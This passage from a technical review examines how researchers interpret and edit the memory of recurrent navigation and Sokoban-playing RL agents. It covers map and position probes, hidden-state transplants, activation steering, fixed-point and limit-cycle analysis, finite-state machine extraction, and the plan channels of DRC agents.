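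The researchers also trained a decoder to draw a floor map from the final memory, limited to places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each map by intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the area they cover together. The average was 32.5 per cent for trained agents and 12.5 per cent for untrained ones. Some of the detail comes from what the decoder learned about ordinary buildings. For example, when an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

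Other decoders predicted where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier, and they made larger errors for positions on detours. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets detours and keeps what it needs to reach the goal. Their error measure may exaggerate the difference, because it divides the error by the distance between the earlier and present positions, which is often small after a loop. A separate decoder of visited places was also less confident about the detour in their published example. This supports their conclusion, but being unable to decode a position is only weak evidence that the agent has forgotten it.

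### How far this carries over to agents with vision

For agents with a camera, the study's appendix gives mixed results. Wijmans and colleagues could not repeat the transplant, because an agent with a depth camera already takes nearly the shortest path and leaves a second agent little to improve. They did repeat the map decoding, with an agent that has a 50-layer convolutional network:

| Map score | Trained agent | Untrained agent |
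|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Accuracy, averaged over free and blocked space | 61.8% | 53.1% |

The untrained memory gave better maps by one measure and worse maps by the other. The researchers suggest that a sighted agent may store something sparser, such as which places connect, because its camera supplies the details when it needs them. They also suspect that agents learn to build maps only when a task has no easier solution. The methods therefore apply to convolutional-recurrent agents, but on this evidence we can't extend to them the finding that the memory contains a floor map. The 1,000-step figure also comes only from blind agents.

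In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) redirected an agent with vision by changing its memory of the goal's location. One part of this agent learns to estimate its location from its movements and occasional camera input. When the agent reaches the goal, it stores the activations that represent its location there. From then on, the LSTM that chooses its actions receives the stored copy as input. The researchers replaced this copy with one from a random place in the arena. The agent went straight to that place and circled it, although no goal was there.

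The false memory was a state that could have occurred in a real run, so confusion is an unlikely explanation for the agent's response. The researchers also silenced the units that most resembled grid cells, which are neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. This did more harm than silencing other units. But the stored goal is a separate input whose meaning the researchers knew from the design. In an ordinary GRU, they would first have to find where the goal is stored.

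### Redirecting a maze agent that has no memory

That search is much easier in a network that keeps the layout of the image. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent with 15 convolutional layers and no memory. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze from above. In training, the cheese it had to reach was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

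The network has 128 feature maps about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid. Mini and colleagues inspected these maps and found 11 in which high values follow the cheese. They tested the 11 maps by resampling, which meant replacing them with the same maps copied from another maze. They then checked whether this changed the agent's most probable action at the point where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40 per cent when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it had the cheese in the same place.

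A control in the appendix weakens the result a little. Over all positions in 30 mazes, resampling the 11 maps changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26 per cent with the cheese at a random location and 0.88 per cent with it at the same location. For 11 random maps, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. Only the chosen maps had the expected larger effect when the cheese location was random, but much of their effect remained when it was the same, so they probably carry other information too.

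The researchers then set a single value in one map, channel 55, to 5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this effect, they computed the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to each target square, which gives a typical probability per step. Averaged over squares, it was 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 maps. At 0.647 per step, the agent would follow a ten-step path exactly only about 1 per cent of the time, though it could still arrive by a less direct route. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest to target.

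They also made a "cheese vector", the layer's activations with the cheese present minus those without it. Subtracting this vector often made the agent ignore the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. The vector therefore seems to encode cheese at one location, not a general drive to find it.

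The edit to channel 55 was easy to choose because the channel's map preserves the maze's layout. The maze has 25 by 25 squares and the map has 16 by 16 cells, so to send the agent to the square 20 across and 5 up, the researcher multiplies both numbers by 16/25 and edits the cell at about 13 across and 3 up. A GRU's hidden state has no such grid, so a vector for "go to that square" has to come from recorded data. The overhead view also helps, because each cell stands for the same part of the maze at every step. In the feature maps of a forward-facing camera, a cell stands for a direction that changes whenever the agent turns. Some recurrent agents, such as the Sokoban player in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, keep a grid in their memory, and similar edits are possible there.

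*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the maze work to several targets. Its agent has no specialised channels for choosing between them. Strongly negative activations mark regions of interest and become much more positive as the agent collects the targets.

### Choosing an intervention for an agent that returns to a dead end

Suppose an agent with a camera and a GRU enters the left corridor at a junction, reaches a dead end, comes out, and goes in again a hundred steps later. Simmons-Edler and colleagues saw agents without recurrence get trapped in small loops, so a lack of memory can cause this kind of behaviour. But an agent with a GRU may have lost its record of the first visit, or it may still have the record and not use it.

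Ablation is a poor first choice. The agent already behaves as if it had no memory of the corridor, so it will probably keep going back in even with units removed. Cutting the history would also remove the record of which items the agent has collected, which could change where it goes for reasons unrelated to the corridor.

A transplant at the junction fits the question best. In each of 50 mazes, the script steers the agent along two routes that end at the junction, with the agent facing the same way, at the same step and with the same items collected. One route visits the left corridor and the other visits the right. The script saves both hidden states, loads each in turn at the junction, and lets the agent steer for long enough to enter a corridor. It then repeats the test with routes that add 100 steps elsewhere after the visit. Here are made-up results for three agents, as the number of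 mazes in which each enters the dead end:

| Memory loaded at the junction | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left corridor, just visited | 41 | 12 | 12 |
| Right corridor, just visited | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Left corridor, 100 steps ago | 40 | 40 | 13 |
| Right corridor, 100 steps ago | 41 | 41 | 41 |

Agent A's choice doesn't depend on which corridor it visited. A probe on the saved states can help show whether the visit is missing from the memory or stored but unused. Agent C avoids the dead end even after 100 steps, so something else causes its returns. For example, it may not recognise the junction when it arrives from another direction.

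Agent B uses the memory of a recent visit but has lost it, or can no longer use it, 100 steps later. The next step is to subtract the average "right corridor, just visited" state from the average "left corridor, just visited" state, and add the difference once at the junction, 100 steps after a visit to the left corridor. With $\alpha = 1$, the added vector is as large as the average difference between real states, and the script can check that no unit leaves the range from -1 to 1. If the agent then enters the dead end in about 12 mazes instead of 40, and adding random vectors of the same length leaves the number near 40, the loss of this information probably explains why the agent returns to the dead end. The vector might still mean "avoid the left" rather than "avoid the dead end", so the researcher should repeat the test at junctions where the dead end is on the right.

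## Describing the memory as a dynamical system or a state machine

The interventions above start from a guess about what the agent has stored, such as a visit to the left corridor. A researcher can also describe how the whole hidden state changes from step to step, without first choosing a fact or a unit to study. They can treat the hidden state as a point moving through a 128-dimensional space and look for places where it settles, or replace its continuous values with a list of discrete states and a table of the transitions between them.

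### Fixed points and slow points

If the features $f$ never change, the GRU applies the same update to the hidden state at every step. A fixed point is a hidden state $h^*$ that this update leaves unchanged:

$$h^* = \Psi(h^*, f)$$

To find one, the researcher starts from a recorded hidden state and adjusts it by gradient descent, with the network's weights held constant, to minimise half the squared distance to its next value:

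$$q(h) = \frac{1}{2} \lVert \Psi(h, f) - h \rVert^2$$

At a fixed point, $q$ is zero. Where $q$ is very small but not zero, the point is a slow point, and the hidden state would take many steps to move noticeably away from it. Slow points are often enough for an agent to hold a value in memory, because its episodes last only a few hundred steps.

Take a single unit with an update gate of 0.1 and a candidate of $\tanh(2h)$:

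$$h_{t+1} = 0.9\,h_t + 0.1 \tanh(2h_t)$$

This unit has fixed points at about -0.96, 0 and 0.96. If it starts at 0.5, it moves to 0.53 and keeps rising towards 0.96. If it starts at -0.5, it falls towards -0.96. It can therefore record a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the agent has the health pack.

Near a fixed point, a small deviation $\Delta h$ changes almost linearly:

$$\Delta h_{t+1} \approx J \Delta h_t$$

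$J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the new hidden state with respect to the old one. Along some directions, called eigenvectors, $J$ simply multiplies the deviation by a number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. The corresponding time constant is the number of steps a deviation takes to shrink to about 37 per cent:

$$\tau = \left| \frac{1}{\log |\lambda|} \right|$$

An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives a time constant of 9.5 steps, and 0.99 gives 99.5. In the example, $\lambda$ is 1.1 at the middle point, so the unit moves away from it. At the outer points it is 0.92, so small disturbances fade with a time constant of about 11 steps. The record of the health pack lasts much longer than this time constant, because the unit keeps returning to the same outer point.

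A network needs a row of fixed points, called a line attractor, to remember a continuous quantity such as a distance. To remember a position on the floor, it needs a sheet of fixed points, called a plane attractor. Along the row or sheet, $\lambda$ is 1, so the stored value neither fades nor grows.

### Choosing an input for an agent that keeps moving

The fixed points depend on the input, which keeps changing as the agent moves. A hidden state that would stay constant while the agent faces a wall may change quickly in front of a door. The researcher therefore has to choose an input to hold constant, and the fixed points apply only to that input.

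Xu and Barak (2020), in *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors*, dealt with this problem in a simple agent that has to find a reward in an arena of 15 by 15 cells. The agent has a 512-unit recurrent network but no camera or convolutional layers. The network receives the contents of the eight neighbouring cells, the agent's last move, and a signal that indicates which of two reward locations is in use. In most of the arena the neighbouring cells are empty, so only the last move keeps changing. Xu and Barak replaced this input with the average of all four moves, which favours no direction.

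They then let the network run on from each recorded hidden state instead of minimising $q$. If it runs for too long, states from many different places may end up at the same few fixed points. To choose the number of extra steps, they took hidden states from new runs, found the 15 nearest states reached this way, and checked how well those 15 predicted the agent's position. Accuracy began to fall at around 25 steps.

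Xu and Barak first trained some networks to report the agent's position and others to report which wall it had last met. They then trained only the output weights for each navigation task. In a typical position network, the slow points formed smooth sheets ordered by position, with roughly one sheet for each wall the agent could have last met. In a typical wall network, the slow points formed four separate points. A network with random weights had no apparent slow points.

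Position networks performed better with new obstacles, while wall networks performed better in a stretched arena. One position network scored 0.73 when the arena contained a randomly placed bar but -0.36 when the arena changed size in both directions, on a scale where a failed trial counts as -1.

The results are a useful check on the method, which recovered structures that suit what the networks had learned to report. The results don't show that training on reward alone would produce a sheet or four points. Choosing the input would also be much harder with a camera, because every image depends on where the agent is looking.

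### ObjectNav agents that look at the floor

*Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation* (Ye, Batra and colleagues, 2021) analyses agents that have a convolutional encoder and perform ObjectNav in scanned buildings. An 18-layer convolutional network processes colour, depth and a label for the object at each pixel. Several GRUs of 196 units each receive its features, the goal, and the agent's position and heading. Most of the GRUs have an extra prediction task, such as predicting how much new ground the agent will cover.

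One version of the agent can only look straight ahead, while another can also tilt its camera. During training, the second version spent most steps facing the floor, although looking ahead would have shown more distant targets. Ye and colleagues propose that a view of the floor is simpler and so disturbs the memory less, which would mean that the agent gives up some information to keep its recurrent state stable.

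Their main evidence comes from replacing the true object labels with ones predicted by another network, which flicker from frame to frame. The table gives success rates in the validation buildings, with the first row from a smaller sample of 300 episodes:

| Object labels | Fixed camera | Tilting camera |
|---|---|---|
| True | 43.3% | 58.0% |
| Predicted | 34.4% | 30.8% |
| Predicted, after further training with them | 33.1% | 34.6% |

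The agent with the tilting camera lost almost half its successes. It may have relied on a steady input and never learned to filter a noisy one, but poor labels could also explain the larger drop, without any role for memory. The labelling network was trained on forward-facing views, and its labels for the floor were especially poor.

The reward may also explain why the agent looks down. The agent earns its exploration reward by entering new areas, so seeing a distant room adds no reward. Ye and colleagues give this reason for a different behavior: the agent doesn't turn round to look for promising directions. A researcher could test the memory explanation directly by replaying floor views and forward views from the same path and comparing how much each changes the hidden state.

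### How smooth and low-dimensional the memory is

To measure smoothness, Ye and colleagues calculated how sharply the hidden state changes direction. If $v_i$ is the change from $h_i$ to $h_{i+1}$, scaled to length 1, the curvature at that step is an angle:

$$c_i = \arccos(v_i \cdot v_{i+1})$$

Curvature is 0 degrees when the hidden state moves in a straight line and 180 degrees when it reverses. The curvature of the observation features, calculated the same way, correlated closely with that of the hidden state in every GRU except the one that predicts coverage, so abrupt changes in what the agent observes go with abrupt changes in most of its memory. This supports the idea that steadier observations make the memory steadier. However, an untrained GRU might show the same correlation, and the study didn't test one. Curvature also ignores the size of each change, so a tiny reversal counts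 as much as a large one.

Ye and colleagues searched for fixed points from 10,000 recorded hidden states for each GRU, holding the input at the average of the observation features from 300 episodes. At 50 of the slow points they found, they counted the eigenvalues with time constants above 10 steps and called this count the memory span. The span was smaller with most of the extra tasks than with none, but larger with the coverage task. They suggest that a smaller span pulls the hidden state towards fewer dimensions and so reduces overfitting.

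The extra tasks do help, since an agent with the fixed camera and none of these tasks succeeded in 30.4 per cent of episodes instead of 34.4. But this doesn't show that they help by reducing the dimensions of the memory. The span is also an incomplete measure of memory, because the unit in the example above could store a fact indefinitely and still add almost nothing to the count. Because the formula for $\tau$ takes an absolute value, an eigenvalue of 1.1 gives a time constant of 10.5 steps, even though deviations in that direction grow.

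Using the average input is another weakness, because the average of a wall and a doorway may be unlike anything the agent ever receives. One component of this average indicated that the target was partly in view, and the results were similar when the researchers set it to zero. A stronger check would be to repeat the search with a few hundred real observations and see which results hold for most of them.

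They measured dimensionality with the participation ratio. If $s_i$ is the variance of the fixed points along the $i$-th principal direction, the ratio is:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Equal variance in three directions and none elsewhere gives a dimensionality of 3. Ye and colleagues describe fixed points spread over about 20 dimensions, which is few for a GRU with 196 units but too many for them to recognise a ring or a sheet. The layout of the fixed points also differed between agents and between GRUs. Their claim that a good ObjectNav agent plans with smooth, low-dimensional dynamics is therefore still a hypothesis.

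The analysis hasn't given the researchers much control over the agent either. Sometimes the agent saw a target early in an episode, approached it, and kept exploring. They tried to correct this by setting the memory's record of elapsed time to near the end of the episode, but performance got worse.

### Hidden states that repeat in a loop

Another way to handle a changing input is to study an agent whose input repeats. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* does this with a 128-unit GRU in random 10 by 10 mazes. The agent receives the 3 by 3 cells around it as a flat list, with no convolutional encoder. Each time it reaches the goal, the simulator returns it to the start but does not reset its hidden state. After several rounds, the agent usually repeats almost the same short path.

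The hidden state then tends to repeat too. If $e_t$ is the agent's position and one round takes $T$ steps, a loop satisfies:

$$\lVert (e_{t+T}, h_{t+T}) - (e_t, h_t) \rVert \leq \epsilon$$

A loop that nearby states also return to is called a limit cycle. The simulator resets the position to the start but not the hidden state, which could have kept drifting.

To test stability, the researchers disturbed the agent slightly and measured the average exponential rate at which the disturbance grew or shrank. They report that mature loops often have rates of -0.1 to -0.4 per step, but their published histogram for the trained GRU peaks at about -0.004. A disturbance halves in about 7 steps at -0.1 and about 173 steps at -0.004. The peak for a random GRU was 0.028, so it is clearer that disturbances shrink in the trained GRU than how fast they shrink.

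Li, who also led the maze study, worked with colleagues to look for such loops in a wider range of agents. Their maze GRU again had no convolutional encoder, but their video game agents passed 64 by 64 colour images through convolutional layers and then a recurrent network. The recurrent networks included GRUs and Mamba, a newer design that also updates a stored state at each step. They found loops with both designs and with two quite different training methods.

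As noted earlier, small differences between copies of an agent tended to shrink after training and grow with random weights. With $\delta_k$ for the difference after $k$ steps, their measure is:

$$\frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \log \frac{\delta_{k+1}}{\delta_k}$$

All the intermediate values cancel, leaving $\log(\delta_K / \delta_0)$ divided by $K-1$. Over the 1,000 steps used, a disturbance could grow a lot at a junction and send the agent the wrong way, and the system would still count as stable if the disturbance had died out by the end.

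### How much the loops explain

We should expect some looping in any network whose updates shrink small differences between hidden states. Suppose each update multiplies the distance between two hidden states by at most 0.95, and a repeating loop of observations lasts 20 steps. After one round, the distance is at most 36 per cent of its original value, and after ten rounds it is at most 0.004 per cent. Different starting states therefore end up on the same loop of hidden states, whatever the observations mean.

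Li and colleagues checked whether loops in the network's hidden state produce the right actions. They recorded the observations from one round and fed them repeatedly to the network, starting from 100,000 random hidden states. After 1,000 steps, they kept only the loops that closed almost exactly and gave the same actions as the original run. Many stable loops failed this test. In the real maze, their actions would have taken the agent elsewhere and changed the observations. A repeating hidden state is therefore weak evidence of a learned route unless it also produces the actions that keep the loop going.

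They also found that similar paths have similar loops. Across pairs of paths, the correlation between the distance separating the paths and the distance separating the centres of their loops was 0.95 for a Mamba agent in mazes. For two agents with convolutional encoders in the game Jumper, it was 0.85 with Mamba and 0.75 with a GRU.

This may partly reflect the input, since similar paths produce similar observations. In a related test, the control consisted of random hidden states adjusted to give the right action at each step. These states have no continuity between steps and don't depend on the observations. A better control would feed the same observations to an untrained network.

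The interventions are stronger evidence that the loops matter. A maze agent usually took about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When the researchers loaded a hidden state from a loop that already followed the best route, the agent took about 50 steps. It still took about 50 when they kept only the combinations of units most closely related to the path and randomised the rest. When they randomised those combinations instead, it took about 250 again. Both papers report these figures for the maze GRU, so the figures probably come from the same experiment.

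The loops are of limited use for a robot in an unfamiliar building. They appear after an agent has solved the same level several times with its memory intact, whereas an ObjectNav agent normally gets one attempt before starting a new episode with an empty memory. Li and colleagues limit their conclusions to episodic tasks and leave for later work the period before the agent settles, which may be the whole episode in ObjectNav.

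### Extracting a state machine

Some memories have only a few meaningful values. An agent that has to collect four items in order needs only five stages to record its progress, although its hidden state contains 128 continuous numbers. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, present a method for turning a recurrent policy into a Moore machine. This is a finite list of states, each with one action, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and observation. Their method has five steps:

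1. Run the trained agent and record its feature vectors and hidden states.
2. Train one autoencoder on the features and another on the hidden states. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. Here each entry of the code must be -1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert the two autoencoders into the agent, so that features and memory both pass through these codes. If performance drops, train the new network to match the original agent's action probabilities.
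4. Run the new network and record every transition. Each distinct memory code becomes a state, and each distinct feature code becomes an observation.
5. Minimise the machine by merging states that behave identically, and observations that always have the same effect.

The rounding in step 2 makes training awkward, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. During training, the method simply ignores the rounding when it calculates derivatives. It also replaces the usual $\tanh$ before the rounding with:

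$$\phi(x) = 1.5 \tanh(x) + 0.5 \tanh(-3x)$$

At $x = 0$, the slope of $\tanh$ is 1, so values quickly leave the range that rounds to 0. The slope of $\phi$ there is 0, which makes the code 0 easier to learn.

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on small GRUs trained for artificial tasks with known solutions. One task needed only the current observation, one needed only an internal counter, and one needed both. In most cases the network with codes performed perfectly as soon as they inserted the autoencoders. After further training, only a version of the third task with the smallest codes was still imperfect, at 98 per cent. Neither autoencoder alone reduced performance in that version, so the errors must have come from combining them.

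They then applied it to six Atari games. Their smallest machine for a perfect Pong player had three memory states and 10 observations. They had to start from the original recurrent agent because they couldn't train such networks from scratch to play Atari well.

### A machine for collecting two items

Suppose an agent has to collect a green armour and then a red one, and touching the red one too early has no effect. If its actions are "seek green", "seek red" and "stop", three states are enough:

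| State | Action | Touches nothing | Touches green | Touches red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing collected | Seek green | A | B | A |
| B: green collected | Seek red | B | B | C |
| C: both collected | Stop | C | C | C |

If the agent touches red, then green, then red again, the machine stays in state A, then moves to B, then to C. The first and third observations are the same but lead to different states, which explains the different behaviour without reference to single units.

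Suppose the extracted machine has two versions of B, because the agent also remembers whether it found the green armour on the left or the right. Minimisation first groups states by action, which puts both versions in the same group, and then checks where each observation leads. Touching red leads both to C, and any other observation leaves each where it is, so minimisation merges them. The smaller machine behaves identically, but it no longer shows that the agent remembers the side. A minimised machine therefore describes only the differences in memory that affect behaviour, and can leave out information that a probe would find.

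The actions in this example are also simpler than a real agent's. A Moore machine assigns one action to each state, and a navigation agent chooses among movements such as left, right and forward. Seeking each armour would therefore need at least three states, one for each movement, and the machine would grow from three states to at least seven. The states for turning left towards the green armour and towards the red armour have the same action, but they stay separate because touching an armour has different consequences in each.

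### When minimisation hides the strategy

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that minimised machines were too compressed to explain how an agent plays. In their machines for Pong and Bowling, a single state covered frames that a human would clearly see as different situations. Minimisation preserves the sequence of actions but can merge situations with different meanings.

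They start from the full machine and simplify only its diagram. They draw a chain of states with no branches as one arrow labelled with its length, and they combine observations that lead from one state to the same next state into one arrow. They also unroll loops that the agent passes through only once. The remaining states are the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

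Next, they test whether each decision matters by removing all but one of its branches and running the agent again. They call this functional pruning. The table shows some of their results with the larger of the two code sizes they tried:

| Task | States, full machine | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | States, minimised | Score: full / pruned / minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
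| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 21 / 21 / 21 |
| Boxing | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 11 | 1,820 / 1,820 / 1,820 |
| CartPole | 8 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 500 / 500 / 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 19 | 204.9 / 197.3 / 147 |

In all seven Atari games studied, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score, so the agents could have played a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the screen.

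For Pong, this seems to contradict the earlier minimised machine, which suggested that the agent needed only the current screen and no memory. Both can be true because the games are deterministic. If every game unfolds in the same way, the screen and the step determine each other, so either is enough to choose the action. The original agent may still use both, since pruning shows what a successful policy could do without, not necessarily what this agent ignores.

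### Scaling to first-person navigation

The Boxing machine has 1,097 states, 1,095 observations and no branches, so it is little more than a step-by-step record of one game. A navigation agent with a camera starts in different places and rarely sees exactly the same picture twice, so each new run could add new states instead of returning to known ones. The machine would then just list what happened in the recordings.

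Lunar Lander illustrates the problem because its episodes vary. Its input is only eight numbers, yet the full machine has 1,389 states and 1,437 observations, so its transition table has about 2 million cells. A recording of 50,000 steps could fill at most 2.5 per cent of them. Minimisation should leave behaviour unchanged, so the fall in score from 204.9 to 147 probably comes from state-observation combinations missing from the table. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their approach reaches its limits as tasks become more random.

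A larger code doesn't solve this. A code with 64 entries has $3^{64}$ possible values (about $3 \times 10^{30}$), and two almost identical hidden states can fall on different sides of a rounding threshold. A smaller code gives a more readable machine, but it may merge situations that the agent treats differently. To check for both problems, a researcher can run the coded agent in new buildings, compare its success rate with the original agent's, and count how many of its transitions are already in the table.

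A navigation agent may also need to remember continuous quantities, such as its position. A state machine that divides a 20 by 20 metre floor into half-metre squares, with 12 headings, would have 19,200 states for position and heading alone. A plane attractor could represent the location with two coordinates. Fixed-point analysis therefore suits remembered positions better, but Ye and colleagues' results show how hard the fixed points are to interpret in a real ObjectNav agent.

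State machines suit the parts of the task that have a few clear stages. For the item-collecting agent, a researcher could build one from only the combinations of units that predict which items the agent has collected. Because it would leave out position and heading, the machine couldn't choose "left" or "right", but it would predict when the agent changes targets. The researcher could then test each row of the table separately by loading a hidden state from another stage, which should make the agent switch to that stage's target.

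## Agents whose recurrent layers are themselves convolutional

Fixed points and state machines describe how a hidden state changes from step to step, but not how the weights produce those changes. Researchers have made the most progress in explaining the weights of agents whose recurrent layers are also convolutional. These agents don't flatten their feature maps before passing them to the memory, so each value in the memory corresponds to a position in the observation. The best-studied ones play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets.

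### The convolutional LSTM

An ordinary LSTM multiplies its input and its previous hidden state by weight matrices. A convolutional LSTM, or ConvLSTM, passes small filters over them instead. Its hidden state $h$ and its memory cell $m$ are both stacks of grids, and each grid in the stack is a channel. With $f_t$ for the feature maps from the convolutional encoder and $*$ for convolution, one update is:

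$$a = \tanh(W * f_t + U * h + b)$$

$$m' = k \odot m + g \odot a$$

$$h' = o \odot \tanh(m')$$

$a$ is the new content. As in an ordinary LSTM, the gates $k$, $g$ and $o$ control how much old content the layer keeps, how much new content it adds and how much it outputs. The layer computes each gate from the same inputs as $a$, but with separate filters. Entry-by-entry multiplication doesn't combine values from different squares, so in these equations information moves across the board only through the filters.

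For a board of 8 by 8 squares with 32 channels, the hidden state holds 2,048 numbers. A full weight matrix from one such state to the next would have about 4.2 million entries, while a set of 3 by 3 filters has 9,216. Nine weights link each channel to each other channel, and they are the same on every square. If they extend a path to the right in one part of the board, they do so everywhere, apart from effects at the edges.

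### The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM agent

*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) to test whether an agent can learn to plan without a built-in planning algorithm. "Model-free" means the agent has no separate component that predicts what the environment will do next.

The version that later studies examined, DRC(3,3), has three ConvLSTM layers and runs all three of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. If $s_{t,n}$ is the memory of all the layers after tick $n$ of step $t$, and $F$ is one pass through the layers, then:

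$$s_{t,0} = s_{t-1,3}, \qquad s_{t,n} = F(f_t, s_{t,n-1}) \quad \text{for } n = 1, 2, 3$$

The board doesn't change between ticks, so any change in the memory between them comes from the network's own computation. The top layer's output also feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick. Each layer receives the average and the maximum of its channels over the whole board, which lets information travel more than one square at a time. The agent flattens the top layer's output and computes the action probabilities and the value estimate only after the last tick.

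A Sokoban level has four boxes and four targets. The agent can push a box but not pull it, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. DRC agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for the first few steps, which gives them extra ticks before they act. This improvement is consistent with planning, but any network that needs several updates to reach a good answer would show it too.

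### Decoding a planned move at each square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC(3,3) agent that solves 97.3 per cent of unseen levels, and probed its memory for two facts about each square. The agent approach direction is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square. The box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Both labels come from what the agent does in the rest of the episode, and a label is "never" if the event doesn't happen in that time.

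The probes are linear. The smallest kind predicts the fact about a square from the 32 cell values at the matching position, and a larger kind uses the surrounding 3 by 3 patch. Bush and colleagues trained them on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on the board itself.

Most squares have the label "never", so they scored the probes by macro F1. The F1 score of a class combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of its true cases that the probe finds. Macro F1 is the plain average over the five classes, so a probe that always answers "never" gets about 0.2. Averaging the class scores that Bush and colleagues report gives these results, with the range over the agent's three layers:

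| Input to the probe | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's cell, one square | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Agent's cell, 3 by 3 squares | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.94 to 0.95 |
| Board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Board, 3 by 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The larger patch helps the baseline much more than it helps the probe on the agent's cell, so most of the information about a square is stored at that square. The baseline is weak, though, because a probe on one square of the board can't detect a wall four squares away, whereas the cell at that square has already received information from the whole board. An untrained copy of the agent would be a fairer control. Bush and colleagues don't report one, but they probed the agent at many points in its training and the scores rose early on, so training accounts for at least some of the result.

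They also tested whether the plan might be a list of moves up to ten steps ahead. Probes for these moves did only a little better than the baseline, even with the whole cell as input. The plan seems to be more like a set of arrows on the board that show where each box should go, but not which box the agent will push first.

### How the plan forms

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows after each tick in levels they had designed for the purpose. In some levels, a chain of arrows grew forwards from a box, and in others it grew backwards from a target. Several chains could grow in the same tick. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from reaching another box and target. A few ticks later, they led the box along a longer route that left the corridor open. In another level, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target,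 then redirected one of them.

To measure the change, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes. The macro F1 of the decoded plan rose over the 15 extra ticks, which they interpreted as the plan improving. But the score measures how well the plan matches what the agent later does, so it would also rise if the agent were settling on a bad plan.

A second test varied how far ahead the agent had to look. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it onto that target blocks the way to another box at the far end. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no extra steps with the shortest corridor, which was two squares long, and three extra steps with the longest, which was 14. In the decoded plans, a path grew backwards from the far end, and the planned push at the entrance changed once the path reached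 it.

### Changing the plan inside the network

A linear probe has one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$. To insert an arrow, or to mark a square "never", Bush and colleagues added that vector to the cell at the square's position:

$$m'_{x,y} = m_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent can take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it can push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chooses the short option. To intervene, the researchers marked the squares of the short option "never" and added one arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random vectors of similar length.

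| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on the agent's path, probably because any strong disturbance along the short path can break the plan there and leave only the long one. Their success rate had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across sets of vectors. Without the changes to the short path, interventions worked less often, especially for the agent's path. Much of the effect evidently comes from blocking squares rather than from the arrow.

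Another experiment is harder to explain by disruption. The agent solved none of 200 levels with the corridor trap unless it had extra steps in which to stand still. When the researchers added an arrow for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, it solved levels it otherwise failed. The results depended on the layer. In the second layer, the stepping arrow worked very well, but the pushing arrow did no better than random vectors.

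### Channels that hold the planned moves

The probes find directions in the 32 values at a square but don't show how the network computes them. Taufeeque and colleagues later examined the filters themselves in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The two studies share one researcher but use different agents. The later agent has the same DRC(3,3) design, but it was trained for 2 billion steps rather than 250 million and receives a 10 by 10 image with one pixel per square.

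The agent's three layers have 96 hidden-state channels in total. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them by eye and found that a probe was hardly necessary, because individual channels already represent planned moves. For example, if a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box right from there.

| What the channel represents | Channels |
|---|---|
| Future box moves in one direction | 20 |
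| Future agent moves in one direction | 10 |
| Moves in several directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The researchers call the first three groups path channels. Many channels are shifted by a square or two from the board, so they had to work out each shift before comparing a channel with the level.

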